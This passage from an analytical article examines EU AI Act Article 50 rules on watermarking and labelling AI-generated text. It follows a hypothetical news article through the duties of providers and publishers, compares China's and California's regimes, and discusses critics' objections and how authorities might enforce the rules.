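HTML fits these rules badly. Bontcheva and colleagues class HTML files as containerised text and text shown on a website as free-form text. The bridge article would therefore need one layer of marking if a chatbot displayed it in a chat window, but two if the chatbot exported it as an HTML file. The European Commission also places source code outside the marking duty, and its definition of source code includes markup languages, so a provider could argue that a web page written by its coding agent needs no mark. Neither document settles the question, but the sentences people will read on the page should probably be marked, since Article 50 exists to help people recognise AI content.

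The guidelines also exempt image descriptions, captions, single words, translations and standard editing, which covers grammar correction and minor polishing. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Anthropic's watermark marks translations even though they are exempt.

### One article from model to reader

Suppose a reporter at a local news site asks a commercial chatbot for a 400-word article about a bridge closure and pastes the reply into the site's publishing software.

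1. The chatbot's provider must watermark the article, which is well over 200 tokens long.
2. When the site publishes it, the site is the deployer. The reporter, as an employee, is not. The closure is a matter of public interest even though it is local, so the site needs a visible label near the headline or at the top of the text.
3. If an editor checks the facts and approves the article, and the publisher takes editorial responsibility, the duty to label it lapses. A spell-check or a quick glance doesn't count.
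4. If the publishing software then has a model rewrite the approved article to attract search traffic, the exception no longer applies and the site needs the label again.
5. A social network that carries the article has no duty under Article 50, because it did not decide to use the AI system. The guidelines encourage it to preserve marks and labels.
6. A reader who copies one 60-word paragraph gets the words without any label. The paragraph is too short for the watermark to be reliable, and the provider may not let ordinary readers use its detector.

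If the editor does the job properly, a publisher can legally run an article written entirely by AI with no visible label and a watermark that readers cannot check. The ten-word summary box is too short to need a watermark, but the guidelines use a very similar case, an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, as an example of text that needs a visible label unless a person has reviewed it.

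The law's two duties serve different purposes, although The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) treats them as contradictory. A watermark is evidence about who chose the words, and the visible label warns readers that nobody checked them. For someone deciding whether to trust an article about a bridge, whether anyone checked it probably matters more than who wrote it. The law is much less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a person wrote the article.

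The complaint in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) is harder to answer. Article 50 requires that people get clear information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". For machine-readable marks, the Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when somebody opens the detector to verify a text. A provider can therefore comply fully while the person looking at the content learns nothing from the mark, which Ball calls "Machine-Only Transparency". The restriction on detectors makes this worse for free-form text, at least until the code's temporary permission for the restriction ends.

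Where the site does show a label, accessibility law also helps crawlers read it. The EU offers publishers free icons based on the letters "AI", with versions that add "generated" or "modified". The code requires the icon, or any equivalent label, to be detectable by assistive technology, so a web developer has to give it a text alternative that screen readers can speak and crawlers can read. But the code doesn't prescribe a single HTML attribute or wording for that text, so a crawler would have to recognise each publisher's version.

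### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text. A service that writes text in a human manner must add a notice at the beginning, middle or end of the text, or display one prominently in its interface. If the service offers copying or downloading, the exported file must include the notice. The service must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, giving the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

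As Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) observes, China extends these duties beyond AI companies to platforms and users. A platform has to check uploaded files for the hidden label and sort them into three groups:

- If it finds the label, it tells readers that the content is AI-generated.
- If there is no label but the user declares AI use, it tells readers that the content may be AI-generated.
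- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible notice or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected.

Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously delete or forge a label. A user can ask a service for text without the visible notice, but the service must keep a record for at least six months and explain the user's duty to label the text.

These rules would cover the reader who gets the bridge article through a social network at step 5, where the EU's duties end. But the hidden label in a file's metadata is still lost when someone pastes the text into a post, and the visible notice is easy to delete, even though deleting it is illegal. The platform then depends on the user's honesty or on style-based detectors. Counting labelled and unlabelled AI posts on Chinese platforms would show whether wider duties raise the labelling rate.

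California's AI Transparency Act covers images, audio and video, but not text. It requires makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in that content, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The state postponed its start to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
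| Hidden mark on copied text | Watermark above 200 tokens | Encouraged only | None |
| Visible label on text | Publisher, unless a person reviewed it | AI service, and users who post it | None |
| Platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | Must check files and label them | Duties from 2027, but not for text |

### How much a duty on providers can achieve

Every site owner has to comply with accessibility law, but only the companies behind AI systems have to watermark. This is AI labels' main advantage over semantic HTML. As with the page-making programs in Opera's survey, a few companies' engineering decisions can determine whether text is labelled. The companies have to do the work once per system, whereas web authors had to get headings and tables right on every page.

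On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the code, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The section for deployers had 219 signatories, including several Lithuanian and Greek news sites and many advertising agencies. xAI, Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The law still applies to them if they offer generative systems in the EU. Under the guidelines, companies outside the code are expected to compare their own methods with its measures and to answer more requests for information.

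Open-weight models are a larger gap. The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to Article 50, so a company that builds a chatbot on an open model and offers it in the EU must mark the chatbot's text. But the duty attaches to AI systems. Somebody who only publishes a model's weights has no duty to mark anything, although the European Commission encourages it. What happens next depends on who downloads the weights:

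- A private person who runs the model at home for personal use has no duty under Article 50, and neither does anyone else for that output.
- A company that builds its own writing tool from the model and uses it in the EU under its own name probably counts as a provider, because the guidelines treat organisations that develop systems for their own use that way. It would then have to mark the text.
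- An anonymous content farm may have the same duties on paper. An authority would have to find its operator before it could enforce them.

California has tried to close this gap for pictures and sound. From 2027, sites that host models for download may not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required disclosures. The EU has no equivalent rule for hosts.

These gaps may affect the labelling rate less than the limits of watermarks do. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of AI texts come from systems that mark their output, that 80% of the marked texts are long enough for a detector, and that the mark survives editing in 70% of those. Somebody with access to every detector could identify 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of AI texts. If every system complied, the rate would rise only to 56%. In the earlier collection of 1,000 texts, half of them by AI, the chance that an unmarked text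 was AI-generated would fall only from 33% to 31%. With any similar figures, short texts and heavy editing would leave more AI text undetected than providers that don't mark their output. This average doesn't apply to people who want to deceive, since they can choose an unmarked model.

### Whether providers can meet the requirements

Some critics think Article 50 requires something generative AI cannot do. *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse et al., 2026), published before the final code, tested the requirements against two kinds of system.

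The first produces synthetic data for training other models. If much of a training set is watermarked, the new model may learn the watermark as if it were a feature of the subject, so a persistent mark can spoil the data. The proposed remedy is to keep two versions, one for people and one for training, though this adds cost.

The second is an automated fact-checker that combines several sources and exchanges drafts with human editors. After enough rounds, nobody can separate the machine's contribution from the editors'. The exemption for standard editing doesn't apply because the system determines which claims are true.

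Schmitt and colleagues also object that the law requires reliability without defining it for systems that give different outputs to the same input.

The final documents weaken part of this critique. Schmitt and colleagues read paragraph 2 as requiring both a mark that people can understand and one that machines can read, and much of the conflict they describe in synthetic data comes from that double demand. Under the guidelines, the machine-readable mark is enough. The code also defines reliability as how often the detector is wrong on text of different lengths and kinds, which doesn't depend on repeatable output. The worry about training data is better founded. The experiment on structural marking showed that a model can pick up a watermark from its training text, though a detectable trace is not the same as a loss of quality. The fact-checking problem also remains, because a watermark weakens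 when people rewrite the words, however well the provider complies.

The law requires only what is technically feasible, so the critics' correct point that no method satisfies all four criteria does not by itself put providers in breach. The guidelines define feasibility by what current technology allows, not by one company's resources, so a provider cannot use its own lack of money as an excuse. The drawback is that the law demands less when the available methods are weaker.

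Paul Friedl objects in Verfassungsblog that Article 50 treats detection as a technical problem that providers can fix, while determined deceivers will strip marks or use systems that never add them. Against them, detectors that work without marks may be the only remedy, but the code makes these optional on the grounds that they are immature. That seems cautious for text, since commercial detectors did well on unedited articles in Graphite's test. However, they also flagged some human articles, so a flag alone would be a poor basis for a legal finding against a writer.

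Friedl also warns that public detectors help deceivers, who can keep editing until the detector finds nothing. The code already limits this risk for text by letting providers restrict access to detectors, but then ordinary readers cannot check anything. Friedl proposes a permanent forum, led by a regulator, in which AI companies, platforms and researchers would have to cooperate, whereas the code's task forces are voluntary.

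### Who checks

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50, except for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Commission's AI Office enforces it for those. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two, so a local news publisher with €1 million in turnover risks at most €30,000.

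Publishers have had to comply with the labelling rules since 2 August 2026, but providers of older systems had until 2 December to mark their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 so far. Text that AI generated before August needs no watermark, but a publisher who releases it now may still have to label it. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how the authorities interpret compliance, because there are no common benchmarks yet. Until there are, the code lets providers test their marks against internal benchmarks and established industry practice.

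An authority could check a provider fairly easily by having its chatbot write a thousand long texts, running them through the provider's detector and counting the misses. It could then run human texts through the detector to count the false alarms. The code obliges signatories to give authorities access to their marking and detection systems on request. Testing a provider this way is far less work than monitoring a million websites, and it doesn't require estimating how much AI text is on the web.

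Publishers are much harder to check. Most of the flagged articles in the American newspaper audit disclosed nothing, but the same articles might need no label in the EU if an editor had read them properly. To prove a violation, an authority would have to show both that AI wrote the article and that nobody reviewed it. A watermark could help show that AI wrote it. On review, the code asks publishers outside the regulated media to describe their process and name who is responsible, but they need not document individual reviews. Under the guidelines, an editorial policy on paper is not enough, so an authority would need evidence from staff or errors in the article that no competent reviewer could have missed.
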